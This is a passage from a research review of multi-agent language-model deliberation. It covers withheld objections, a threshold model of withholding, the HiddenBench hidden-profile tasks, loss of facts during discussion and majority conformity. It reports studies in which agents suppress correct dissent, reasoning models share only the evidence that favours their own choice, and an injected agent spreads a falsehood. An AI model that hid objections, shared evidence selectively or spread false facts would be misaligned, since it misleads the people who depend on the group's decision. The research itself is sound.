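| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

When their earlier answers were visible, agents running on three of the four models still represented the premise of the answer they had just abandoned. The fourth model, Llama, scored close to zero. When the earlier answers were hidden, agents on all four models represented the premise.

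Hiding the agents' earlier answers changed their behaviour even more than their scores. Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its first answer and on 89% when "(answer submitted)" replaced it, with nothing else changed. Llama gave in less often when its answer was hidden. Leaving an agent's earlier answers out of the prompt to save space could therefore change how easily the group reaches agreement.

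The kind of pressure also mattered. When the scripted agents attacked the premise by saying that the Sagrada Família is in Italy, Gemma gave in on 52% of questions and Llama on 97%. When they correctly placed it in Spain but named the wrong capital, Llama gave in on only 8%.

### Why a represented premise is not a belief

Ni and Zou warn against concluding that these agents privately still believed in their first answer. In their tests, the premise appeared even when the agent could not see its earlier answer, so the model can work out the premise again from the question. A model that reads about the Sagrada Família may compute "Spain" whatever it then does with that information.

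A low score is just as hard to interpret. In one test, a coordinator told every agent which answer to report, whatever the agent itself believed. The premise score fell to 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.04 or less for the other models, compared with 0.48 to 0.79 when the agents answered alone. Nobody had argued with these agents, so they had no reason to change their minds. They probably did not need to work out the premise once they knew what to say. Llama's score of 0.03 therefore does not show that its agents were persuaded.

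Changing the activations gives better evidence that the premise still matters. When Ni and Zou pushed them towards the original premise, the original answer became the most likely next word in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B. Pushing towards an unrelated place did so in 8% and 9%, respectively. The same intervention had no effect on Gemma or Llama. The Qwen figures probably overstate the effect, because Ni and Zou chose the strength of the push after seeing which worked best.

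Reading activations has not so far given groups better answers. In a free debate among three copies of each model, Ni and Zou counted votes using the answers they read from the activations. In the first round, these votes were no more accurate than the stated answers for any of the four models. The method also requires facts that the model already knows, which were only 3% to 9% of the facts they tried, and access to the model's internals.

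### A model of how withholding locks in an error

An agent that hides its disagreement does not necessarily harm the group, since others may still speak up. Mansuri and colleagues built a mathematical model to work out how much withholding a group can survive. Each agent in the model has a private answer and a public one, and either can be right or wrong. In each round, an agent sees the public answers of several others. If the majority agrees with its private answer, it states that answer. If the majority disagrees, one of two things happens:

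- With probability c, the withholding rate, the agent states the majority's answer. It then adopts that answer in private with probability a, the internalization rate.
- With probability 1 − c, the agent states its own answer.

An agent that states its own answer may also reconsider it, with probability ρ (rho) times the share of the answers it sees that differ from its own. When it reconsiders, it ends up with the right answer with probability r.

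To find out whether a group can recover from a wrong consensus, take the worst case, where nearly everyone is wrong. A small share Z of the agents have the right answer in private, and they all face a wrong majority. Three groups of agents determine how many will be right after the next round:

1. Right agents that withhold make up a share cZ. They keep the right answer in private with probability 1 − a.
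2. Right agents that speak up make up a share (1 − c)Z. Everyone they see disagrees, so they reconsider with probability ρ and lose the right answer with probability ρ(1 − r).
3. Wrong agents see a share (1 − c)Z of right answers. This leads some of them to reconsider, and a share ρr(1 − c)Z of all agents switches from wrong to right.

Adding these up and dividing by Z gives the factor by which the correct minority grows in a round:

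growth factor = c(1 − a) + (1 − c)(1 − ρ(1 − r)) + (1 − c)ρr

This simplifies to:

growth factor = 1 − ca + (1 − c)γ, where γ = ρ(2r − 1)

The net correction rate, γ, is the rate at which reconsidering turns wrong answers into right ones minus the rate at which it turns right answers into wrong ones. Withholding objections does damage by exposing more agents with the right answer to internalization (the term ca) and by leaving fewer of them to correct the others (the term (1 − c)γ).

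The correct minority grows if the factor is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Setting the factor equal to 1 gives the critical withholding rate:

c* = γ / (γ + a)

Suppose a = 0.5, ρ = 1 and r = 0.8. Then γ = 1 × (1.6 − 1) = 0.6, and c* = 0.6 / 1.1, or about 0.55. If agents withhold 40% of the time, the growth factor is 1 − 0.2 + 0.36 = 1.16, so the correct minority grows by about 16% per round. If they withhold 70% of the time, the factor is 1 − 0.35 + 0.18 = 0.83, and the minority shrinks until the wrong consensus is complete. The real change is a little slower than calculated here because agents see the answers from the previous round, but the threshold c* is the same.

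If agents never internalize what they say, a = 0 and c* = 1. The group can then recover at any withholding rate below 100%, because the agents that keep quiet still have the right answer and may state it later. If reconsidering is no better than chance, r = 0.5 and γ = 0, and the group cannot recover even if every agent speaks up.

The threshold matters mainly for groups that start out wrong. As long as γ is positive, a group in which everyone is right stays right at any withholding rate, since nobody has an objection to withhold. Above the threshold, the right and the wrong consensus are both stable, and the number of members who were right at the start determines which one the group reaches. Majority voting has much the same weakness, so discussion adds little to it above the threshold.

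### Testing the model with real agents

Mansuri and colleagues tested these predictions on nine language models. In their main task, five agents on a hiring panel count positive findings about two candidates. All five get a briefing with three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. Uninformed agents also get private notes with two more findings for the stronger candidate and one more for the weaker, so their total favors the weaker candidate by four to three. Informed agents get notes that bring their total to five to four in favor of the stronger candidate. The researchers varied the number of informed agents from zero to three, which set how many agents would be right at the start.

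They also varied the instructions. One version told agents to be honest because "a lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement". A second gave no such instruction. A third told agents that the team valued agreement, that they should defer to the emerging consensus unless certain it was wrong, and that their evaluation would depend partly on team cohesion.

Agents withheld objections more often under the cohesive instructions than under the honest ones. For each combination of model and instruction, the researchers estimated c, a and γ from the conversation logs and compared the withholding rate with the threshold. They measured the gain from discussion as the accuracy of the final majority minus the accuracy of a majority vote taken beforehand. As predicted, the gain shrank as withholding rose further above the threshold. Teams instructed to value cohesion mostly had high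 withholding and little gain.

Models that reason before answering withheld less, but they were still above their threshold under all three instructions. When they stated the majority's answer, their private answer usually moved with it, and this high internalization rate lowered the threshold. Turning reasoning off or down raised both net correction and the gain from discussion in all six models where the researchers could do so, but had no consistent effect on withholding.

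The reasoning models also tended to share notes that supported their own choice and withhold those that pointed to the right one. The much weaker gpt-4o-mini shared more of the decisive evidence and gained more from discussion, though it made worse use of what the team had shared.

The pattern appeared again on HiddenBench, a set of hidden profiles, and on MedEInst, a set of medical diagnoses, where the gains were small. It was unclear on MuSiQue, where agents combine facts from several documents. The estimated net correction on MuSiQue was always negative, so the model predicted that no group could recover from a wrong majority, yet discussion still helped somewhat. Mansuri and colleagues point out that MuSiQue has free-text answers, so wrong agents often give different answers instead of forming a single wrong majority.

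Agents also withheld objections more often when their private evidence was weaker. Withholding was least common on HiddenBench, where each private clue rules out an option, and most common on MedEInst, where most clues are neutral. The task affected withholding about as much as the instructions did. Some apparent conformity may therefore be a reasonable response to weak evidence.

### What happens when a program sets the withholding rate

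These comparisons show that withholding and poor results go together, but a difficult task could cause both. Mansuri and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which a program controlled what the agents appeared to say. The researchers wrote down their predictions beforehand and tested four of the models on the hiring task and HiddenBench.

In one version, the program replaced each agent's public answer with the majority answer that agent could see, which sets c to 1. This removed nearly all of the gain from discussion, so most of the gain depends on visible disagreement, at least in these tasks.

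In another version, the program published each agent's private answer, which sets c to 0 and makes withholding impossible. This raised the gain only for gpt-4o-mini, because the other three models already gave the same answer in public and in private almost every time.

That result affects how to interpret the withholding rates, because they also count agents that have seen new evidence since their last private answer and changed their minds. The researchers broke down the count and found that in most of these rounds, the reasoning models' private answers agreed with the majority, as did the shared evidence. Public and private answers differed mainly for gpt-4o-mini and under the cohesion instruction. A high measured withholding rate is therefore a warning sign, but in newer models it may mostly reflect agents that no longer object.

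### Why speaking up may not be enough

Instructing agents to be honest may not be enough to preserve a correct minority, because its survival also depends on how often agents adopt what they state and how often they correct each other. Suppose agents nearly always adopt what they state (a = 0.9) and rarely correct each other (γ = 0.1). The threshold for withholding is then 0.1. Even a withholding rate of 20% is above it, so the growth factor is 1 − 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.90 and the correct minority still dies out.

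In the hospital example, the clinic agent would object, but the group would soon drop the objection. Pitre and colleagues found that a lone correct agent seldom brought a group to the right answer, which suggests that this is common.

Hao and colleagues tested how much seeing correct answers helps an agent that is wrong. They took 250 agents that had a wrong answer and kept it when they reconsidered alone, and showed each of them four other answers without any reasoning. When none of the four was right, 5.6% of the agents still reached the right answer. When one was right and the other three agreed on a wrong answer, only 14.0% did. The share rose to 61.2% with two right answers and 89.2% with three. In the real discussions, about half of the agents in this position had no peer with the right answer, so more honesty from the others would not have helped them.

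Making agents more stubborn also has a drawback. When Hao and colleagues told the agents most likely to adopt another's answer to stay independent, those agents made fewer harmful changes but also fewer helpful ones, and accuracy did not measurably improve. The instruction worked well only when the researchers used the answer key to give it to agents that were initially right, which nobody can do in practice.

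Better individual answers may not improve the group's decision. On questions where copies of one model disagreed, their individual accuracy was 42.2% after reconsidering alone and 45.9% after reading each other's reasoning. But majority-vote accuracy over all 4,900 questions was 77.35% in both cases, and sharing the reasoning used 57% more text. The copies had only one round of discussion, so this result does not rule out a benefit from longer or more varied discussions.

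### Limits of the model

Mansuri and colleagues model every answer as right or wrong. They show that the threshold formula also holds with more options, but an objection often doesn't support a rival answer. For example, the clinic agent might accept the new booking system only if the outage is split into three parts. The model cannot represent such a condition, or a requirement that no agent has raised.

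The experiments also don't let agents explain to each other why they disagree. This makes the rates easier to measure, but argument changed many answers in Hao and colleagues' tests. The model underestimates how often real teams recover from a wrong majority because it doesn't include the effect of newly shared evidence.

The model's account of reconsideration is also uncertain. In the model, agents reconsider more often when they see more disagreement. When the researchers shuffled the amount of disagreement in the logs, they found this pattern in only a minority of cases. They therefore use γ only to describe how answers changed, and do not claim that dissent caused the changes.

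The gap between public and private answers also depends on how the private question is asked. In the hiring task, the prompt for the public answer shows the agent its own previous recommendation, and the prompt for the private answer does not. Ni and Zou found that this kind of difference can have a large effect on how often agents give in, so it could account for part of the gap. The public prompt also asks for a private recommendation next to the public one, which may suggest to the agent that the two should differ.

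Mansuri and colleagues discarded that extra answer and used the one from the separate call, because a model that has just answered in public tends to keep its private answer consistent. They report that this choice hardly affects the withholding rate but does affect internalization and reconsideration. Since c* is calculated from those two, a team could be above the threshold with one method and below it with the other.

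## What happens to facts and requirements that only one agent knows, or none?

An agent can leave out a decisive fact without hiding any disagreement. Suppose that in the hospital example, only the systems agent has a note that the outage will last twelve hours, and only the clinic agent has a note that the clinics can manage for only four. Together the two notes are a strong argument against the plan, but neither agent has both, so neither has a reason to object, and each may treat its own note as a minor detail.

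### How HiddenBench builds a hidden profile

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks. Each task has a short scenario, several options, facts that all agents receive, and facts that only one agent receives. The shared facts favour a wrong option, and nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

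The researchers had GPT-4.1 write 200 candidate tasks, then tested each one by having GPT-4.1 agents choose an option without discussion. They kept a task if agents given all the facts were right at least 80% of the time, and agents given only the shared facts and their own private ones were right at most 20% of the time. This left 57 tasks, to which they added three of their own and five adapted from experiments with people.

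In one of the researchers' own tasks, four agents lead a village that must evacuate before heavy rain returns. The villagers can go to West City over a bridge, to East Town through a tunnel, or to North Hill by a driveway or walking trails. All four agents know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town offers shelter and volunteers, and that the school at North Hill lacks privacy. They also know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails, so North Hill looks like the worst choice. Each agent has one private fact:

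- Agent 1 knows that the river is just below the bridge.
- Agent 2 knows that a dam upstream is about to release water.
- Agent 3 knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- Agent 4 knows that a massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

Agent 1's fact alone suggests that the bridge is still passable, but combined with agent 2's, it means that the bridge will soon flood. Together, agent 3's and agent 4's facts place the fire on the route to East Town. That leaves North Hill, because cars can still use the driveway. If agent 4 says nothing, the group can rule out West City, but East Town still looks better than North Hill.

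### Accuracy before and after discussion

Li and colleagues tested fifteen models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. Single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time on average. When the researchers divided the facts among several agents, accuracy after discussion was 30.1%. They also gave three of the tasks to 24 groups of four people.

| Who decided | Tasks | Facts divided, before discussion | Facts divided, after discussion | All facts, before discussion |
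|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3 | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65 | 21.7% | 67.1% | 98.1% |
| Fifteen models | 65 | 8.2% to 21.7% | 30.1% on average | 80.7% on average |

Discussion closed only part of the gap, 54% for people and 31% for GPT-4.1 on the three shared tasks. GPT-4.1 also wrote and filtered most of the full set, so selection partly explains its low scores there before discussion and its high scores with all the facts. Selection doesn't explain its scores after discussion, because the researchers didn't use those scores to choose tasks.

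Larger or stronger models did not consistently pool facts better. Within Google's Gemini 2.5 family, accuracy after discussion rose with model size, from 39.4% for Flash-Lite to 55.0% for Flash and 67.1% for Pro. But the GPT-5 models did not do substantially better than the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, even though they reasoned well when they had all the facts. GPT-5-nano gained nothing from discussion, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 percentage points lower after discussion than when it had all the facts. These models date from 2025, so the results do not show how well current models pool facts.

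Adding agents did not help either. The gain from discussion was 34.8 percentage points with three agents and 0.6 with seven, although groups of six gained more than groups of five. But groups of different sizes worked on different tasks, with only five tasks for each size above four, and larger groups had more private facts to pool.

### Sharing facts and using them

Li and colleagues tested whether the agents failed to share facts or to use them by attaching everything each agent knew to its first message in 18 of the tasks. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, so the agents could nearly always work out the answer once the facts were in the messages.

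In another version, an extra agent summarised what the others had already disclosed. This raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to 24.1%, but Gemini-2.5-Flash's rose from 17.3% to 71.3%. The researchers conclude that the agents fail at disclosing facts, not at reasoning about them. The Gemini result makes that less certain, because a summary adds no private facts. It may have helped the agents use facts they had overlooked, or led them to disclose more. Gemini-2.5-Flash's starting accuracy on these tasks was also far below its 55.0% on the full set, so the gains might be smaller on other tasks.

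Asking agents to share information is less effective. On three tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information differed raised accuracy from 23.3% to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. The standard instructions limited each message to one or two sentences, which was probably one obstacle. More rounds would give agents more room to share, but accuracy rose only from 10.8% with five rounds to 23.3% with fifteen, then fell to 13.3% with twenty. With so few tasks, the drop may be due to chance.

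A short procedure did much better, raising accuracy on the 18 tasks to between 72.7% and 80.0% for the three models tested. In two rounds, each agent shared one or two facts relevant to the decision and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarised the best evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. The experiment did not separate the effect of sharing facts from that of questioning the leading option.

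### Training agents to share

Developers can also train a model to pool facts. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, did this with an artificial task in which a team looks for the best of four options. Each option is rated −1, 0 or +1 on each of five attributes, and the best option is the one with the highest total. Each agent sees only some of the ratings.

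The task is simple enough for a program to calculate how much each message helps. The program uses the ratings an agent knows to work out the probability P that the correct option is best. The agent's surprisal is −log₂ P, which is high when the correct option looks unlikely. The reward for sharing a rating depends on how much it lowers the listeners' total surprisal. For example, if a rating raises P from 1/4 to 1/2 for each of two listeners, each one's surprisal falls from 2 bits to 1, so the message is worth 2 bits. Repeating a rating that everyone already knows is worth nothing.

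A fact can also mislead at first. If the best option has one poor rating, sharing that rating early makes the option look worse until agents share its good ratings. Chen and colleagues therefore did not penalise agents for sharing true ratings that temporarily raised surprisal, though they did penalise invented ratings.

They then tested the trained models on HiddenBench, which was not part of the training.

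| Model | Private facts disclosed, before and after training | Accuracy, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68.5% → 74.3% | 64.2% → 75.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 24.5% → 33.9% | 64.6% → 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9.9% → 15.3% | 33.9% → 40.0% |

All three models disclosed more and answered better. Training on the final outcome alone worked slightly better for Gemma (41.2%) but worse for the two Qwen models. But disclosure predicts accuracy poorly across models. Before training, Qwen3-4B was as accurate as Qwen3-8B, even though the share of private facts it disclosed was about a third as large. Its agents may have passed on conclusions, such as "the bridge is unsafe", without the underlying facts. Some HiddenBench tasks may also need fewer facts than intended, because the filtering compared agents that had all the facts with agents that had only their own, and did not test the effect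 of removing a single fact.

Agents can also share more information without sharing it fairly. Mansuri and colleagues found that reasoning models tended to share the notes that supported their own choice.

### Facts that disappear during a discussion

Even after an agent has stated a fact, later messages may omit it. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tracked such omissions in discussions of questions drawn from 710 Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly, and from 1,044 news articles on disputed issues.

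For each case, GPT-5 split the background into atomic facts, short statements that make sense alone and contain one piece of information. It marked a fact as issue-critical if leaving it out could change how people understand or judge the issue. A typical case had about eight issue-critical facts. When three people checked these labels, their average match with the labels was 0.767, but their agreement with one another was only moderate, at 0.541.

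GPT-5 divided the facts into four overlapping sets, so that no agent had all of them but every fact was in at least one set. Each agent received one set and an assigned answer, yes or no, and wrote an opening post that was supposed to mention every fact in its set. The agents then discussed the question for three rounds. In the full network, every agent read all the others' posts. In the chain, agents read only their immediate neighbours' posts, and in the tree, they read only the posts of the agents directly above and below them.

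After each round, GPT-5 checked which facts each post still contained. The researchers compared these with the facts the agents had received, using the Jaccard index:

J(X, Y) = number of facts in both X and Y / number of facts in either

For the whole system, X is the set of facts the agents received and Y is the set of facts in their latest posts. The judge could only choose from the original list, so this retention score is the share of those facts that at least one agent still states. It was close to 100% in the opening posts. The table gives the scores for critical facts after the third round.

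| Model | Reddit: full | Reddit: tree | Reddit: chain | News: full | News: tree | News: chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.5% | 35.3% | 36.0% | 32.2% | 27.6% | 27.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.7% | 77.4% | 77.5% | 64.8% | 61.9% | 63.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 78.3% | 77.2% | 78.1% | 71.5% | 70.2% | 70.9% |

The largest loss was with GPT-4.1 in a chain, where nearly 73% of the critical facts about a news story disappeared from the posts. The paper's stated maximum, 72.4%, is the result for the tree. The choice of model mattered more than the network's structure, which made a clear difference only for GPT-4.1. Some of GPT-4.1's losses may reflect a concise style, since its summaries of news articles in a separate test averaged 87 words, compared with 133 for Qwen and 146 for Gemini.

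Rewriting alone does not explain most of the loss. When GPT-4.1 agents revised their news posts three times without reading anyone else's, they lost 19.2% of the critical facts, compared with 67.8% in the full network. Agents in the full network had to fit their response to the others into one paragraph, which probably left less room for facts.

Over the same rounds, the agents' answers became more alike. Wan and colleagues measured this with stance entropy:

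H = −(p_yes log p_yes + p_no log p_no)

Here p_yes and p_no are the shares of agents that answer yes and no. With logarithms to base 2, entropy is 1 for an even split, 0.81 for a three-to-one split, and 0 for unanimity. For GPT-4.1, entropy fell from round to round in all three networks. The judge had to label every post yes or no, so the measure cannot distinguish a firm answer from a hesitant one.

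Some of the convergence may come from agents abandoning the answers they were assigned at the start for the one the model would have given anyway. When the researchers showed each model the full background and asked it directly, its answer matched the group's final majority in 59% to 76% of cases.

Agents told to be stubborn kept more varied answers but retained about as many facts as the others. A group mixing GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen retained 59.8% of the critical facts in the news cases, compared with 35.7% for a mix of three GPT models. But the three models in the first group averaged 56.2% when each was tested separately in the full network, so most of that advantage could come from including models that lose fewer facts.

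### Is a fact lost when nobody repeats it?

Like people in a meeting, agents may rely on a fact without repeating it. In an example from Wan and colleagues, a woman asks whether it would be wrong to let her boyfriend miss their holiday because he has not renewed his passport. In the first round, one agent mentions how long the passport has been out of date. In the next two rounds, it never mentions the passport but still argues that she should remind him one last time, which makes sense only if the passport needs renewing.

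The scoring also counts some partly preserved facts as lost, because the researchers told the judge not to select a fact that a post only partly supports. If the clinic agent first writes "the clinics can manage four hours without bookings" and later "the clinics are worried about downtime", the fact counts as lost. The strictness is useful here, because only the four-hour figure shows that a twelve-hour outage is too long. Surviving facts were on average slightly more abstract than those that disappeared (2.73 versus 2.33 on a five-point scale), so precise limits may be especially at risk.

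Wan and colleagues also report a retention score for individual agents, which compares each agent's latest post with the facts it started with. This score is harder to interpret because it falls when an agent adds facts from others as well as when it drops its own. An agent scores 50% if it keeps all four of its facts and adds four from others (4/8), but also if it keeps only two of the four and adds none (2/4). In the passport case, the agent ended with two of its six original facts and one new one, so it scored 2/7, or 28.6%. In the first round among GPT-4.1 agents in the full network, the score for critical facts in the Reddit cases fell to 35.0%, while the group still stated 79.0% of those facts.

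But in this experiment, an agent's prompt after the opening post contained only the question, its own previous post and the posts it could read from others, not the original list of facts. A fact missing from all of these could come back only if a model guessed it. HiddenBench agents, by contrast, keep their facts in their instructions throughout the discussion. The losses that Wan and colleagues found may therefore be smaller in systems that keep the source material in every prompt, but they did not test such systems.

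In the first test of whether the missing facts matter, GPT-5 judged whether the facts still present in the posts would seriously mislead a reader about the original story. After one round, it judged that they would in 31.0% of the Reddit cases and 33.9% of the news cases. After three rounds, the figures were 64.5% and 58.4%. This is a serious problem for anyone who reads only the final posts. The test does not show that the agents misunderstood the story, because it uses the same lists of restated facts as the retention score.

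The amount of information lost only weakly predicted which cases became misleading. The correlation between retention and a misleading result was −0.259 for the Reddit cases and −0.305 for the news cases, so retention accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in either set. Losing one condition or exception can matter more than losing several background details.

The second test measured the agents' decisions. Wan and colleagues chose Reddit cases where people almost all agreed and where a single model with the full story gave the right judgment. After discussion, the group's majority was wrong in 19.2% of these cases. This is better evidence of harm because it does not depend on what the posts repeat, but it does not show that lost facts caused the errors. Because the single model was right in every chosen case, the group could only match it or do worse. The agents also started with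 only part of the story. A group that kept the full facts in every prompt would be a fairer comparison.

A false fact from one agent can spread while the facts that would refute it are lost. When Wan and colleagues gave one agent in each news discussion a plausible falsehood, it appeared in 58.9% of the final results in the full network, and only 19.3% of the critical facts remained. GPT-4.1 recognised all of these falsehoods when it had the complete article. The paper compares the 19.3% with 46.5% without the malicious agent, but its main results give 46.5% for the Reddit cases and 32.2% for news.

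### Requirements that nobody raised

HiddenBench and *The Deliberative Illusion* both start from a complete list of facts and give every fact to at least one agent. Neither can therefore detect a requirement that no one considered, because it would not be on the list.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined failures in seven popular systems on more than 200 tasks with six expert annotators. Their examples include Wordle and chess programs that missed requirements. The rules of these games are public, so a reader can check a program against them even if no agent mentioned the missing rule.

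The researchers sorted the failures they found into fourteen types, three of which bear directly on omissions. In information withholding, an agent does not pass on something useful it has. In premature termination, the work ends too soon. In the third type, the system checks only part of its result or none of it. Either of the last two could result from an unconsidered requirement, but the labels do not show whether anything was missing. None of the fourteen types is specifically for a requirement that no agent raised.

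Chen and colleagues used the same types to compare conversations before and after their training. The percentages pool results for three small models on HiddenBench, a set of questions that require combining documents, and a set of mathematical problems.

| Type of failure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Information withholding | 18.5% | 18.7% |
| Premature termination | 6.8% | 8.8% |
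| No or incomplete verification | 51.3% | 45.9% |

Agents disclosed more of their private facts, but withholding did not decrease, possibly because a conversation can be labeled as withholding for a single missing fact. Disclosing three facts out of four instead of two would not remove the label. Incomplete checking became less common but still affected nearly half the conversations, and premature endings became slightly more common.

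The fourteen types also miss many of the problems developers encounter. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compared them with its own list of 65 types, drawn from research papers and from problems reported on GitHub. Of the GitHub problems, 63% belonged to types with no equivalent among the fourteen. That figure covers failures of all kinds and does not separate out overlooked requirements.

These omissions are difficult to count because the system often appears to have finished normally. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, 75.17% of failures produced no error message, and people noticed them only by inspecting the output. Most of Gemini-2.0-flash-lite's failures were answers that lacked the detail the task required. When several models used the final answer and the correct answer to judge why a run had failed, they often disagreed about the details.

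Reading the full record of a run does not solve the problem. *MASIF* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to search 1,828 records, 1,048 of them from Cemri and colleagues' collection, for what it calls implicit failures. Two people then checked 45 of the records and found 21 failures that the model had missed, but only five of the 21 were found by both. A missing requirement is even harder to find, because the record may contain no trace of it.

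None of these figures measures how often agents fail to consider a requirement. To measure that, researchers would need a list of requirements the agents had not seen.

### Why discussion cannot supply what all agents miss

The other agents can learn the clinic agent's downtime limit through discussion because it is in the clinic agent's prompt. The clinic agent may mention it unprompted, or another agent may ask how long the clinics can manage without bookings. The record-retention rule is in no prompt, so no agent can simply pass it on.

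Chen and colleagues' reward for asking questions has the same limit. An agent earns it only by asking for a rating that a teammate has, even if a rating that nobody has would decide the choice. This makes sense in training, since a question that no teammate can answer does not help the team find the best option. But it means the agents learn to find information within the group and get no reward for noticing when the whole group lacks it.

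A language model can also draw on what it learned in training. If the systems agent mentions that the supplier will delete the old database, another agent might recall that hospitals usually have to keep records. Adding agents makes this more likely only if they tend to miss different things. Suppose each of three agents has a 30% chance of recalling the rule. If those chances are independent, the probability that all three miss it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. If the agents are copies of one model that always think of the same things, the probability stays at 70% however many there are.

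Training is also unlikely to include rules specific to one organisation. An agent may know that health records usually have a minimum retention period without knowing that this hospital must keep bookings for eight years. It could ask, but the answer would have to come from a document or a person outside the discussion.

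## Do pressure to agree and signs of closure make agents leave things out?

In the hospital example, the clinic agent might not notice that the twelve-hour outage conflicts with its four-hour limit until the other two agents have approved the plan. What the agent reads just before it answers may affect whether its objection gets recorded. Deliberation procedures often combine several kinds of pressure in one prompt, and each could affect the objection differently.

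| What the clinic agent reads | How the group could lose the objection |
|---|---|
| A majority: both other agents answer "approve" | The agent takes the approvals as evidence that the outage is acceptable |
| An instruction to agree: "Reach a shared decision" | The agent approves because an objection would go against its instructions |
| A tally: "2 of 3 approve" | The agent treats the decision as nearly settled and completes the count |
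| A moderator's summary: "We agree that Sunday is the best day" | The agent comments only on what the summary contains, and downtime is not in it |
| A last-round notice: "This is the final round" | The agent gives a short answer and does not start a new topic |
| A forced vote: "Accept or reject the plan" | The agent would accept a shorter outage, but the ballot has no room for conditions |

The tally, the summary, the last-round notice and the forced vote are closure signals because they suggest that the discussion is ending. A majority or an instruction to agree can influence an agent at any point.

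To test closure signals directly, researchers would give one agent an objection or requirement that becomes relevant late in the discussion, add or remove a signal at random, and count how often the agent raises it. A brief search of the literature found no such experiment, though one may exist. The closest experiments either leave out the objection or change several pressures at once.

### The pull of a majority

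In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) studied how agents respond to a majority when they have no other reason to choose. *Science Advances* published the study in August 2026. According to the preprint, the agents chose between two meaningless options, "k" and "z", which had equal support at the start. A program picked one agent at random, showed it a list of the other agents and their choices, and asked which option it wanted to support. The program repeated this until all the agents agreed or each had chosen about ten times.

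The agents exchanged no arguments, had no memory and could not see their own previous choice. Nobody told them to agree.

To describe the results, let m be the lead of option k, which is the number of agents supporting k minus the number supporting z, divided by the size of the group. With 30 agents for k and 20 for z, m is 0.2. For all but one of the ten models, the probability that an agent chose k was close to:

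P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. The parameter β (beta), which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random. If β is 1, a lead of 0.2 gives k a 60% chance, equal to its share of supporters. If β is 3.75, the same lead gives k an 82% chance.

The expected lead among agents that choose again is 2P(m) − 1, or tanh(βm), which is about βm when m is small. A small lead therefore tends to grow if β is above 1 and to shrink if it is below 1. Full agreement requires a higher β, because a few agents keep switching at random. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that β must exceed about ½ ln N for N agents, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

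In 20 runs with groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement every time, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. For most models, β fell as the group grew, so agreement became very unlikely beyond a certain size. The researchers put this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tried. All of these models date from 2023 or 2024.

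Researchers disagree about why large groups fail to agree. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) repeats the measurement and attributes the limit to perception. It reports that agents always followed a three-to-one majority, whatever the group's size, but had trouble recognising narrow majorities in large groups. De Marzo and colleagues found no major difference between models or list lengths on simple counting tasks, so they attribute the effect to the social setting in the prompt.

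The disagreement matters for tallies. If agents have trouble reading a long list, a printed count would make narrow majorities easier to follow. In a group of three, however, an agent can already see both other answers, so "2 of 3 approve" gives it no new information about them. Any extra effect of the tally would have to come from the suggestion that the group is nearly finished.

The study shows that many models follow a majority without any argument or instruction, but not that they drop objections. An agent choosing between two equally good options, k and z, has nothing to object to, and copying others does no harm. De Marzo told ScienceAlert, a science news site, that the results do not show that agents can already work together on complex tasks.

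The researchers' university warns in a press release, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* (AlphaGalileo), that agents can agree completely on a wrong decision. This experiment could not test that because neither option was wrong. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) reports that two follow-up preprints found signs of models conforming to incorrect answers and unsafe values.

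In one of the preprint's checks, models choosing between options named "yes" and "no" strongly preferred "yes", and even a unanimous group did not always override this preference. Agents voting on the booking plan might likewise lean towards "approve" regardless of what the others say. But a preference between two bare words may not carry over to a plan with known drawbacks.

The agents could not see their own previous choice, which may also have made them easier to sway, as it did for most of the models Ni and Zou tested.

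### Instructions about how to discuss

Telling agents to value team cohesion made them withhold more objections in Mansuri and colleagues' hiring task, so an instruction can add to the pressure of a majority. In the jury simulation *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026), a milder instruction to be open-minded tripled how often Llama-4-Scout agents changed their votes but had no effect on GPT-4o agents. The study ran each combination of model and instruction only three times, so these estimates are rough.

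The jurors voted repeatedly, and the discussion ended after three consecutive voting rounds without a change or after 150 turns. Some juries never reached a verdict, so repeated voting does not always lead to agreement. The number of changed votes does not show whether jurors gave up sound objections or corrected mistakes.

### Voting and consensus rules

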